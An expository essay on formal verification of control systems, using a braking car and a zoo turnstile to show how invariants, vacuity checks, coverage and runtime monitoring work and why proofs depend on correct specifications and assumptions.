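# Whether verified guarantees for control systems depend on the correctness of their specifications

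## What is proved when a controller is verified

A control system consists of a controller and a plant. The controller is the software or rule that chooses actions based on measurements, and the plant is the physical process those actions steer. In a self-driving car, the plant is the moving car. For an insulin pump, one of the examples in Ravanbakhsh's *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018), the plant is the patient's body.

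Engineers mostly check controllers by running them in many situations and looking for failures. This testing cannot establish that a controller has no faults, because nobody can run every situation. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property in every situation the model allows. For the insulin pump, the property might be that blood glucose stays between 70 and 200 units at all times. An unsuccessful attempt usually ends in a counterexample, such as a course of events in which glucose reaches 230 after an hour, and the designer then repairs the controller and tries again. Some attempts end with neither a proof nor a counterexample, since many tools make only a best-effort search for a proof.

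Chip makers were the first to adopt formal verification on a large scale. In *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems*, a written round table with seven specialists, Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera (2021) recall the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor. Testing was unlikely to find the bug, which led to a charge of US$475 million against Intel's earnings. Software developers have been slower to adopt the method. Panellist Oleg Sokolsky expects software that controls physical machines to be harder still to verify, because the model has to include the machine's surroundings as well as the code.

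### A car and an obstacle

A car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle must stop before reaching it. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a theorem prover, works out this problem with a stop sign in place of the obstacle, which doesn't change the mathematics.

Write $p$ for the car's position, $v$ for its speed, $a$ for its acceleration and $S$ for the position of the obstacle. In the plant model, position changes at the rate $v$ and speed changes at the rate $a$. The model also keeps $v$ from falling below zero, because braking does not make a real car reverse. The controller reads $p$ and $v$ and picks $a$. It can accelerate the car at a rate $A$, brake at a rate $B$, or keep the car still if it has already stopped.

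The environment is everything outside the controller and plant that affects the outcome, which here means the obstacle. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents an automated-driving model in which an obstacle may appear anywhere ahead as long as the car still has room to brake to a halt. That restriction is an assumption, a formal statement about the plant or environment that the proof takes for granted. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no software can keep a fast car from hitting an obstacle that appears one metre ahead. The car example also assumes that the brakes deliver $B$ and that new measurements arrive at most $\varepsilon$ seconds apart.

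The requirement is the formal property the system must have, here $p \le S$ at every moment. The requirement and the assumptions together make up the specification, which the verifier checks the system against. However, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan note in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* that many companies reserve the word "specification" for a high-level description of the software itself.

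Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It takes 4 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres. The general formula is $v^2/(2B)$, where $B$ is the braking rate. The controller cannot keep accelerating until 40 metres remain, because once it has chosen to accelerate, it may not check the distance again for $\varepsilon$ seconds. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of a second and the acceleration $A$ is 2 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2.01 metres in that time, reach 20.2 metres per second, and then need 40.8 metres to stop. The rule that Quesel and colleagues derive therefore lets this car accelerate only if at least about 42.8 metres remain.

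### "Always", "eventually" and "if"

Requirements on controllers usually concern time, and engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. A slightly richer requirement for the car would be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\textit{obstacle ahead} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\,(v = 0)\bigr)$$

The formula is read as "Always, if there is an obstacle ahead, then eventually, within eight seconds, the car stands still." The letter $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", so the condition in brackets must hold at every moment of the drive. $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", or at some moment within the time window set by its subscript. The operator "until" joins two conditions, as in "the brakes stay on until the speed is zero".

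The arrow means implication, which is weaker than "if" in everyday speech because it is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. On an empty road, the bracketed part is true whatever the car does, so if no obstacle ever appears in the model, the whole formula holds whatever the controller does. A proof that succeeds although part of the requirement plays no role in it is called a vacuous pass.

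Two versions of temporal logic are in common use. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from the late 1970s, describes signals that are either true or false and change in discrete steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued quantities such as speed, and time windows such as the eight seconds above.

Both formulas for the car, this one and the plain $\mathbf{G}(p \le S)$, are closed-loop properties because they describe how the controller and plant affect each other over time. "If fewer than 40 metres remain, the output is 'brake'" is an open-loop property because it concerns a single output of the controller. An open-loop property is easier to check, but proving it does not by itself show that the car stops in time.

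### How a verifier reaches a verdict

**Model checking** explores every state the model can reach. The tool starts from the initial states, computes every state reachable in one step, then every state one step further, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, the path that led there is the counterexample. If the search ends without reaching one, the requirement holds. This works well when the number of states is finite, and it also works for models whose only continuous quantities are clocks, which the tool Uppaal handles. But a car has infinitely many positions and speeds, and no algorithm can settle every case for models that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Tools for such models often replace the motion with a coarser version that allows more behaviour than the original, so an engineer has to check by hand whether each counterexample can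 occur in the original model.

**Deductive proof** avoids listing states by means of an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. The requirement $p \le S$ will not serve as one for a fixed obstacle. A car one metre short of the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies it, and a moment later does not. What works is the stronger condition that the car can still stop:

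$$p + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le S$$

Quesel and colleagues ask three things of an invariant. It must hold initially, which the specification stipulates. It must imply the requirement, which it does because $v^2/(2B)$ is never negative. And one round of controller followed by plant must preserve it. There are three cases to go through. If the car is standing, nothing changes. If it is braking, $p$ grows at the rate $v$ while the braking distance shrinks at exactly the same rate, so their sum stays constant. If it is accelerating, the controller's rule has already made sure that room to stop will remain after $\varepsilon$ seconds. By induction the condition then holds after any number of rounds, and it does so for every positive value of $A$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ at once, because the argument uses only the symbols. In the logic of KeYmaera the claim just proved is

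$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [(\textit{ctrl};\,\textit{plant})^*]\,(p \le S)$$

or in words: if the initial conditions hold, then every run of the controller and plant in turn, repeated any number of times, ends with the car not past the obstacle.

Finding the invariant is the hard part and often requires a person, but a failed proof attempt can help. When Quesel and colleagues omitted the controller's rule about accelerating, KeYmaera produced a counterexample with the stop sign at 0 and the car at position −23 with a speed of 986. A tenth of a time unit later, the car was at 75.79. The specification did not rule this out, although no real car does this. The unfinished proof also contained an unproved condition, $B \ge v^2/(2(S-p))$, which is the braking rule in another form. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same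 technique, a loop invariant checked in the successor tool KeYmaera X, to a controller from the Autoware driving software.

**Reachability analysis** computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. For the car, one would start with a small box of possible positions and speeds and use the equations of motion to compute how the whole box moves over time. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the tool encloses it in a somewhat larger, simpler shape, such as a polyhedron or an ellipsoid. If this shape doesn't overlap with the forbidden states, the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach. Most such analyses cover a limited period of time. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, these analyses are largely automatic, but for nonlinear systems they can handle only up to a few tens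 of variables.

**Barrier certificates** are functions whose sign separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. The function must be zero or negative in every initial state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts on the safe side would have to cross zero to become unsafe, and the function's decrease there prevents the crossing. This argument doesn't require solving the equations of motion. For a car under braking, the natural candidate is the invariant expression $p + v^2/(2B) - S$. Its value falls as long as the car is moving and brakes slightly harder than $B$. (A car at rest needs a separate argument because its state doesn't change.) Standard numerical methods can search for barrier certificates when the equations are polynomials, but there is no general procedure for other nonlinear systems.

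### How a verified system can still fail

The running code may differ from the verified model. Quesel and colleagues first verify a version of their controller that reacts at the exact instant the car crosses the last safe braking point. The proof is correct, but that controller would need a sensor that measures position and speed continuously, so any controller a manufacturer installs will be different. The description of *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* says "all bets are off" for systems that do not fit their model, and it proposes checking at runtime that the real system still behaves as the model does.

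Or the verifier may have a bug. Provers are programs, and they run on other programs.

The remaining possibility is a wrong specification. Good recent examples of all three failures come from ordinary software, not controllers. In April 2026, kirancodes.me took lean-zip, a file-compression program with correctness proofs in the theorem prover Lean, removed the theorems and documentation to avoid biasing the search, and had the language model Claude look for bugs. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code, but the search found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack and was caused by a missing specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which all the proofs assume is correct.

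Kobeissi (2026) counted thirteen vulnerabilities that had escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the verified specification and proof code, including a wrong constant. Bhargavan (2026) replied for the developers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that they always tell users what they verify and against which specifications, and announced clearer documentation. The Ethereum Foundation's review of a different proof lists three standard assumptions behind it: that the prover's kernel is correct, that the code extraction is correct, and that the authors translated the official specification correctly. These assumptions correspond closely to the three failures.

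The intent behind a system is what the people who commission it want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks the specification against the intent and the world. Validation is supposed to find mis-specification, which takes two forms.

A requirement can differ from what its writer intended. If $p$ denotes the centre of the car, a car that satisfies $p \le S$ may already have its bumper in the obstacle. An assumption can also be false where the system is used. On a wet road the brakes might deliver 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, and the car from the example then needs 80 metres to stop, while its controller allows for about 43. In both cases the proof is still mathematically valid. Quesel and colleagues show how to weaken the braking assumption by planning with the car's minimum guaranteed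 braking force and a factor for road conditions, but someone still has to choose numbers that are low enough.

Such mistakes seem to be common. Knut Åkesson, another member of the round table, reports from work with industrial partners that when a tool finds a violation, the fault often lies in the formal specification rather than the implementation. But the tool reports no violation when a mistake makes the requirement too weak, because the proof succeeds.

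In specification gaming, a system satisfies its specification but defeats the intent behind it, which is possible when a requirement is too weak. For example, a controller that never lets the car leave its parking space satisfies $\mathbf{G}(p \le S)$. An engineer is unlikely to design that controller by hand, but synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, could more realistically produce it because the search has no other description of the task.

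## Why a proof cannot certify its own specification

A wrong requirement and a false assumption both leave the proof valid, so it is natural to ask for a further proof that would rule them out. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to do, has a compact way of showing why the further proof runs into the same difficulty. Write $W$ for the assumptions about plant and environment, $C$ for a description of what the controller does, and $R$ for the requirement. A verified controller comes with a proof that

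$$W, C \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails", so $R$ is true whenever $W$ and $C$ are true. The verifier takes $W$ as given and checks whether $R$ can be derived. It does not check whether $W$ is true of an actual road or whether $R$ is good enough.

The form goes back to *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* by Jackson and Zave (1995), who write $E$ for the facts about the environment and $S$ for the controller's behaviour. They call $S$ the "specification", a narrower use of the word that excludes the assumptions and the requirement. The letter $W$, for "world", comes from a condensed version that Carl and Elsa Gunter published with Jackson and Zave in 2000. In her account of these papers, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing", not just the most important one.

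### A turnstile at the zoo

Jackson and Zave's example is the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the controller can neither sense an entry nor stop one directly. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. A proof that the software meets the zoo's requirement therefore has to rely on facts about how the turnstile's lock affects entry.

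One such fact is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. Another is that nobody can push a locked barrier. The last concerns timing. Hydraulic damping keeps at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. After the last push that a coin has paid for, the controller therefore has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. If it always does so, and never unlocks while pushes equal coins, then at all times

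$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}$$

Someone has to find these facts by examining the turnstile, and observation could refute them. Jackson and Zave prefer a controller that delays locking, because another coin may arrive and make the lock unnecessary. Suppose the damper wears out, so that a second visitor can push half a second after the first. A controller that waits 700 milliseconds would then let the second visitor in free, although the proof is still correct.

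The programmer is badly placed to discover the worn damper. As Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements*, a specification in his sense contains enough for the implementer to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. This is convenient, but it also means that neither the programmer nor the verifier has a reason to look at the turnstile.

### Two ways to hit the obstacle

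For the car, let $d$ be the distance left to the obstacle, and let the brakes deliver $B = 8$ metres per second squared, a reasonable value for a dry road. In terms of $d$, the invariant for stopping in time becomes:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

At 20 metres per second the right-hand side is $400/16 = 25$. If we ignore the delay between measurements, the controller may let the car travel at that speed until 25 metres remain, and then it must brake. The proof that $d$ never falls below zero is valid.

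On a wet road the same brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared. Braking over a distance $d$ reduces the square of the speed by twice the braking rate times $d$, so at the obstacle

$$v^2 = 400 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 25 = 200$$

and the car arrives at $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1 metres per second. That is roughly 51 kilometres per hour, with half of the original kinetic energy left. The theorem is still true, because it covers only brakes that deliver 8. In 1993 a wet runway in Warsaw defeated assumptions in the braking logic of an airliner in a comparable way.

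Now suppose the road is dry and every assumption is true, but the engineer measures $d$ from the centre of the car. If the car is 4.5 metres long, its front bumper is 2.25 metres ahead of the centre and reaches the obstacle after 22.75 metres of braking. At that moment $v^2 = 400 - 2 \cdot 8 \cdot 22.75 = 36$, so the car hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second. The requirement holds throughout, because the centre of the car never passes the obstacle.

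Adding an assumption to $W$ can never invalidate a proof, so a verifier gives no warning when an engineer assumes too much. It also gives no warning when the requirement is too weak.

### Deriving the specification from a more general one

It seems that a proof could catch the mistake about the car's centre. The engineer could write down a more general requirement, that no part of the car touches the obstacle, and try to derive it from $d \ge 0$, where $d$ is the distance from the car's centre to the obstacle. The derivation would fail because the bound is 2.25 metres too small, and the engineer would correct it to $d \ge 2.25$.

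This is a real improvement, but the general requirement has now taken the place of $R$, and nobody has derived it from anything. The length of the car is now an assumption, which becomes false if somebody mounts a snow plough on the front. One could start from the even more general requirement that nobody gets hurt. This is closer to the intent, and it covers a danger that the others miss, that the car behind may run into one that brakes hard. But deriving a specification from it requires assumptions about other drivers and about what human bodies can withstand, which are much harder to check than the length of a car.

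Jackson and Zave ask how broad the requirement for a zoo turnstile should be. It might concern the barrier, the admission of visitors, the zoo's profits, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. In the last case, the developers might properly recommend selling the zoo for its land. Jackson and Zave decide where to stop, then list the events the requirement is about and describe in plain English how to recognise each one, such as a visitor putting a valid coin into the slot. The choice of requirement belongs to the customer. A prover cannot check the descriptions or the choice, because each connects a formula with something that is not a formula.

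Even in this small example, the customer's wish changes when it is written in logic. The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter. No controller can ensure that, since a queue or a police cordon may block them, so Jackson and Zave require only that the controller itself not prevent entry. The change is sensible, but only somebody who knows what the zoo wants can judge that. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, likewise describes requirements validation as highly dependent on knowledge of the field.

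A similar regress arises for the verifier, which is itself a program that needs verifying. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), John McCarthy, who wrote some of the first papers on proving programs correct, answers that a widely used verifier is a single program and may deserve extensive human work. He adds that the verifier can also be run on the proof of its own correctness. This check is inconclusive in principle, but he thinks a bug is unlikely to take exactly the form that would make the verifier wrongly accept that proof.

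Thousands of projects can rely on one examination of a shared verifier, but the requirement and assumptions for a new car are new and need their own examination. One remaining doubt McCarthy lists is that a specification may not describe what the person who ordered the program wanted, and he recommends redundant specifications. A conflict between two descriptions of the same wish shows that at least one is wrong, but two descriptions may also agree because their writers share a misunderstanding.

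### Properties that seem to need no specification

Some tools prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, without the user having to write a specification. These proofs still rely on a specification, which the toolmaker takes from the definition of the programming language and which is the same for every program.

A programming language's definition of an error does not always match what an engineer would call an error. In C, a signed integer that grows too large is an error by definition, but an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, is allowed to wrap round to the other end of its range. Suppose a programmer stores the positions of a car and an obstacle as unsigned 32-bit numbers of centimetres and subtracts one from the other to get the remaining distance. If the car stops one centimetre too far forward, the result is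 4,294,967,295 centimetres instead of −1. The controller then treats nearly 43,000 kilometres of road as free and can accelerate. A checker that follows the language definition exactly reports no error.

Proofs also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The braking rule divides by $2B$, so proving that the program never divides by zero requires a lower limit on $B$, which either the user states or the code enforces. The tool's proof also depends on the compiler and processor following the language definition.

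Many people use and examine implicit specifications, so a mistake in one is more likely to be found than a mistake in a requirement that two engineers wrote for one vehicle. But implicit specifications are also very weak, because a program can be free of run-time errors and still steer the car into a wall.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

An assumption about the plant implies what the sensors should show, and a computer can check this against the measurements while the system runs. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, is a systematic way to do so. It starts from a model already verified in differential dynamic logic, the logic of the KeYmaera provers, and derives from it, by proof, an arithmetical formula about two successive sets of measurements. If the formula is true, some run of the model leads from the first set to the second, so the safety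 proof covers what has just happened. If it is false, the real system has departed from the model, and a fallback action such as emergency braking takes over.

ModelPlex can also check each command before the plant carries it out. An unverified controller may then drive the car as long as it chooses only actions the verified one could have chosen. A further monitor checks whether disturbances up to a stated size could make the current command unsafe over the next cycle.

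On the wet road, the car begins to brake at 20 metres per second, 25 metres from the obstacle, with measurements every tenth of a second. At the first measurement, the model predicts 19.2 metres per second, but the car is travelling at 19.6, so the formula is false and the monitor raises the alarm. By now 23 metres remain, and at 4 metres per second squared the car needs 48 to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, so it still reaches the obstacle at 14.1 metres per second. Monitoring helps most when an assumption fails visibly and early. For example, a brief test of the brakes 60 metres before the obstacle would have triggered the same alarm with enough room to stop.

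A designer can prepare for slippery roads by building a maximum braking shortfall into the monitor, but that maximum is then a new assumption. The monitor also depends on its sensors. A skidding wheel turns more slowly than the car moves, and if its sensor reads 19.2 metres per second, comparing speeds raises no alarm. The monitor also raises no alarm in the dry-road example with the misplaced centre, because that car behaves exactly as the model predicts until its bumper hits the obstacle.

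Monitoring also misses assumptions that nobody has written down. *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (Nguyen, Hoque and colleagues, 2018) describes one that led Honda to recall 1.5 million vehicles. Between model years, Honda had replaced a transmission bearing with an improved design but had not updated the control software to match. The mismatch could damage the transmission and stall the car, and nobody identified it for five years.

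Nguyen and colleagues try to recover such assumptions from recorded behaviour. Their tool Hynger collects signals from simulations and passes them to Daikon, a program that proposes conditions that held in every recorded run. If a quantity never went above 50, Daikon may propose that it is always at most 50. Mismatches are then found by comparing the software's assumptions with the plant's behaviour. In a model of a power converter, the method detected that a change to the plant had violated a tolerance the software assumed. But the proposed conditions are guesses from a finite number of runs, and somebody still has to prove or reject them.

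Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) observe in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* that, in practice, specifications leave out much of what a complex system does. They therefore compare the finished system directly with its model, giving both the same inputs and measuring how far apart the outputs are in time and value. If the outputs stay close, the system resembles the model even in respects that no requirement mentions. Their best-effort search may miss differences, and the comparison is reassuring only if there are independent reasons to trust the model.

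### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a more drastic conclusion in his 1988 article *Program verification*. He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a causal process, and people can predict how a physical process will turn out only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility".

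Fetzer's argument outraged many specialists. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) reviews the better replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young concede that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the Boolean function it is meant to compute. They consider the gap too small to matter, and argue that anyone who denies a useful relation between the two must also give up mathematical models in physics. They regard verification as a science whose predictions are highly accurate but not mathematically certain. John Dobson and Brian Randell think the verifiers had exaggerated what their work could achieve, and that Fetzer mistook a proof, which is evidence that a program will run correctly, for an explanation of why it does.

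In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin objects that Fetzer's argument fails because it leaves out specifications. Fetzer's thesis is indeed easy to refute if it is a claim about every possible specification. For example, every refrigerator, even one without a plug, satisfies the specification that a refrigerator is never both cold and not cold. We can be completely certain of this without an experiment because the specification excludes nothing.

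McCarthy sees a confusion between two kinds of specification, which he illustrates with a program that controls landings at an airport. One kind relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance by requiring that it clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The other kind requires that the aircraft land safely, which depends on sensors, radio links, pilots who obey, aircraft in working order, and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these, one can prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second. McCarthy regards this as ordinary applied mathematics, with whatever philosophical problems applied mathematics already has.

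In the notation used for the car, McCarthy's theory of pilots and radio links is $W$, whereas Fetzer's original worry concerns the gap between $C$ and the physical machine that is supposed to behave as $C$ describes. The replies are convincing about that gap, because manufacturers design chips to behave like Boolean functions and test them for it. They are much less convincing about $W$, because pilots and wet roads are not made to fit a model.

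Barwise largely grants this. He distinguishes the correctness of a program, meaning that the machine carries out a given algorithm, from the correctness of a computer system, meaning that it does the intended job in the world. The second also requires a model of the system's surroundings and users, and he writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He adds that many faults in released programs come from situations the designers did not anticipate. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had made a similar argument in 1985. Ladkin reads him as saying that designers must work from a model of the problem and that verification can only establish how the program relates to that model. Critics now raise the same difficulty about plans to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the whole world.

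So Fetzer's conclusion is too strong as a judgment of verification. He is right that verification cannot make engineers certain about physical events, but no other method can either.

### What the guarantee is worth when the specification is right

If $W$ is true and $R$ is what people want, the proof rules out every failure the controller's design could cause, including failures at speeds and distances no test driver would think to try. The proof also narrows the possible causes of an accident to the specification, the prover, and any difference between the controller in the car and the one in the proof.

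How accurate the assumptions must be depends on the conclusion. Barwise suggests that if the axioms are close to the facts, and the world is continuous enough, the conclusions will be close to the facts too. Suppose the brakes deliver 7.5 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, an error of about 6 per cent. The stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 metres to 26.7, so the conclusion that the car stops after about 25 metres is still roughly right. But the obstacle stands at 25 metres, and the car reaches it at 5 metres per second, so the conclusion that the car never hits the obstacle is false.

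Planning with the minimum guaranteed braking force, as Quesel and colleagues do, avoids this but makes the car drive more slowly. If that minimum is 4 metres per second squared, the car can travel at no more than 14.1 metres per second when it is 25 metres from an obstacle, where the old controller allowed 20. It has to approach every obstacle at the lower speed, even on dry days, unless it can reliably tell how slippery the road is. An icy road that allows 1 metre per second squared would lower the limit to 7.1.

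## How a faulty controller can be proved safe

The wet road and the misplaced centre both cause a controller that meets its specification to fail. Other mistakes in a specification are more serious, because they let a prover accept a controller that would hit obstacles even on a dry road with the distance measured correctly. Even a prover with no bugs can accept such a controller if the specification accidentally excludes the situations in which the controller would fail.

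The simplest way to prove a faulty controller safe by accident is to use a requirement whose precondition never occurs. Suppose an engineer takes the requirement $\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{obstacle ahead} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\,(v = 0))$ and mistakenly connects "obstacle ahead" to a signal that is always false in the model. A controller that never brakes then satisfies the requirement. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the problem's original name, "antecedent failure", to a 1994 paper by Beatty and Bryant.

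Contradictory assumptions can make a model empty. In differential dynamic logic, an engineer writes an assumption as a test, and the logic discards any run that fails it. The theorem covers only the runs that remain. If one engineer assumes that obstacles appear at least 50 metres ahead, and a colleague adds that they appear at most 40 metres ahead, the range of the sensor, no position satisfies both assumptions. No run then completes even one round of the control loop, so any property that was true at the start can be proved to hold throughout, for any controller.

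An engineer can catch this by also proving that at least one complete round exists. The other accidents need finer checks.

### Replacing parts of the requirement

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave the first formal treatment of vacuous passes in 1997, after finding many in new hardware designs. Under their definition, which Ball and Kupferman restate in *Vacuity in Testing*, a requirement passes vacuously if it contains a part that can be changed in any way and the model still satisfies the requirement.

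Nobody can try every change, but for a part that occurs only once it is enough to try the hardest one. Making "$v = 0$" false makes the car's requirement harder to satisfy, and so does making "obstacle ahead" true. (In general, a part under an even number of negations becomes "false" and a part under an odd number becomes "true"; the left side of an arrow counts as negated.) The engineer therefore runs the model checker on two further formulas:

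$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{obstacle ahead} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\,(v = 0)$$

If the model satisfies the left formula, no obstacle ever appears in it. If it satisfies the right formula, the car comes to a standstill every few seconds whether or not there is an obstacle. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the right formula, so this check detects it. The check misses the same car if the requirement is only $\mathbf{G}(p \le S)$, because the parked car makes no part of that formula irrelevant.

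A part that occurs more than once is harder to deal with, because the replacement that makes the requirement hardest to satisfy in one place may make it easiest to satisfy in another. Take the requirement "if the brake light is on now, it is on at the next step". The original definition requires replacing "the brake light is on" with every formula that the model's signals can express. In a model where nothing ever changes, all these formulas keep their value from one step to the next, so the requirement passes vacuously. Adding an unrelated blinking signal changes the verdict to "not vacuous", because replacing the brake light with that signal makes the requirement false. The verdict changes even though the brake light behaves as before.

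Armoni and colleagues removed this oddity in 2003. They replace the part $\psi$ of a requirement $\varphi$ by a new signal $x$ that may take any value at any moment, and ask whether the model still satisfies the result, written

$$\forall x.\ \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$$

For LTL, this check is in the same complexity class as model checking. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the repair fails for branching logics, which can also express that some future is possible. Their own definition works for both kinds of logic, but the check takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL, a branching logic.

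The idea also applies to systems that are too large to verify, which engineers can only test. Ball and Kupferman count a set of tests as passing vacuously if it would also pass a stricter requirement. If the complete system would also pass the stricter requirement, something that the specification's writer expected to happen cannot happen. Otherwise, the engineers need more tests, for instance some with obstacles.

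### Vacuity without a system

Engineers who want to synthesise a controller have no system to run these checks on, because the specification comes first. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, therefore define a property of the specification alone. A specification is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to $\forall x.\ \varphi[\psi \leftarrow x]$ for one of its parts $\psi$. Their example concerns a device that grants requests:

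$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{busy} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant}) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\neg\textit{busy} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant})$$

The device must eventually grant when it is busy and also when it isn't, so "busy" is irrelevant and the whole formula reduces to $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant}$. Another of their examples is less obvious:

$$(\neg\textit{busy} \wedge (\textit{busy}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{ack})) \vee (\textit{busy} \wedge \textit{ack})$$

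Here $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". If the device isn't busy now, "busy until acknowledged" can hold only if the acknowledgement arrives now. Both halves therefore require an immediate acknowledgement, so the formula is equivalent to *ack*. Its writer probably intended some kind of waiting.

One could also call a specification inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, even though this one allows the irrelevant part to differ from system to system. Suppose each part of the specification matters in some system that satisfies the whole specification. These systems can be combined into one system with several possible starting states. The combined system satisfies the specification, and every part matters in it, so it satisfies the specification non-vacuously.

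To run the check, a tool looks for a sequence of events that satisfies the original formula and violates the changed one. This is no harder than checking whether a formula can be satisfied. For a controller that must respond to an environment, the time needed rises to doubly exponential, the same as for checking whether any controller can meet the specification.

A positive result does not always indicate a mistake, since $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{grant}$ may be exactly what the customer wants. But someone who distinguishes two cases usually expects them to differ, so the reason they don't is worth checking.

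### Changing the system

Coverage checks alter the system and keep the requirement fixed, the reverse of what vacuity checks do. The hardware verifiers adapted them from software testing. A tool might flip the value of a variable in one state or disable one branch of the program, then run the model checker again. If the altered system still passes, the specification does not constrain the altered part.

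Disabling the car's braking branch violates $\mathbf{G}(p \le S)$, so the requirement covers braking. The requirement still holds when the accelerating branch is disabled, so it does not require the car to go anywhere. An engineer who sees this result might add a requirement that the car reach its destination.

Coverage matters because people write specifications by hand. Ball and Kupferman note that the specification's author is often also the system's designer, so the designer has probably overlooked any behaviour missing from the specification. A coverage tool doesn't depend on the designer's attention, but it can only alter what somebody has put into the model.

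### A car that needs the obstacle to move

The vacuity checks described so far come from hardware, where systems have finitely many states. Selvaraj and colleagues found subtler versions of the problem in differential dynamic logic. They constructed two faulty driving controllers and proved both safe in KeYmaera X. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) extended the work with further examples and a link to control engineering.

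Their car has two controllers. A nominal controller does the ordinary driving and can be any algorithm at all. A safety controller checks each acceleration it requests and overrides the unsafe ones, so only the safety controller needs a proof. In the letters already used for the car, each round of the model has four steps:

1. The environment places the obstacle at any position $S$ with $S - p \ge v^2/(2B)$, that is, anywhere that leaves the car room to brake at the rate $B$.
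2. The nominal controller requests any acceleration $a$ between $-B$ and $A$.
3. The safety controller passes the request on if $S - p \ge v\varepsilon + A\varepsilon^2/2$. Otherwise it brakes harder than $B$.
4. The car moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds.

The requirement is $p \le S$. The assumption in step 1 is legitimate, but step 3 is faulty. Its right-hand side is the farthest the car can travel before the next check, so the safety controller ensures that the car won't reach the obstacle in this round. It doesn't account for the car's speed at the end of the round.

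Selvaraj and colleagues start with the car at rest, 1 metre from the obstacle (they give no units, but metres and seconds fit). The safety controller checks once per second, so $\varepsilon = 1$. The maximum acceleration is $A = 2$, the braking rate is $B = 3$, and the nominal controller requests 1.8. The test compares the gap of 1 with

$$0 \cdot 1 + \frac{2 \cdot 1^2}{2} = 1$$

and passes, only just. After a second the car has travelled 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 metres per second. The remaining gap is 0.1 metres, and the distance it needs to stop is

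$$\frac{1.8^2}{2 \cdot 3} = 0.54$$

(Both versions of the paper print $2^2$ instead of $1.8^2$ here, which gives 0.67 and doesn't affect the argument.) The safety controller may brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, but stopping within 0.1 metres would take 16.2, well beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver, so a real car would hit the obstacle.

The crash does not happen in the model. The next round begins with step 1, where the obstacle's old position now fails the test because 0.1 is less than 0.54. The logic therefore discards the run in which the obstacle stays where it was. In every remaining run, the obstacle has jumped from 1 metre to at least 1.44 metres, so the car can stop in time. The theorem is true because it covers only these runs.

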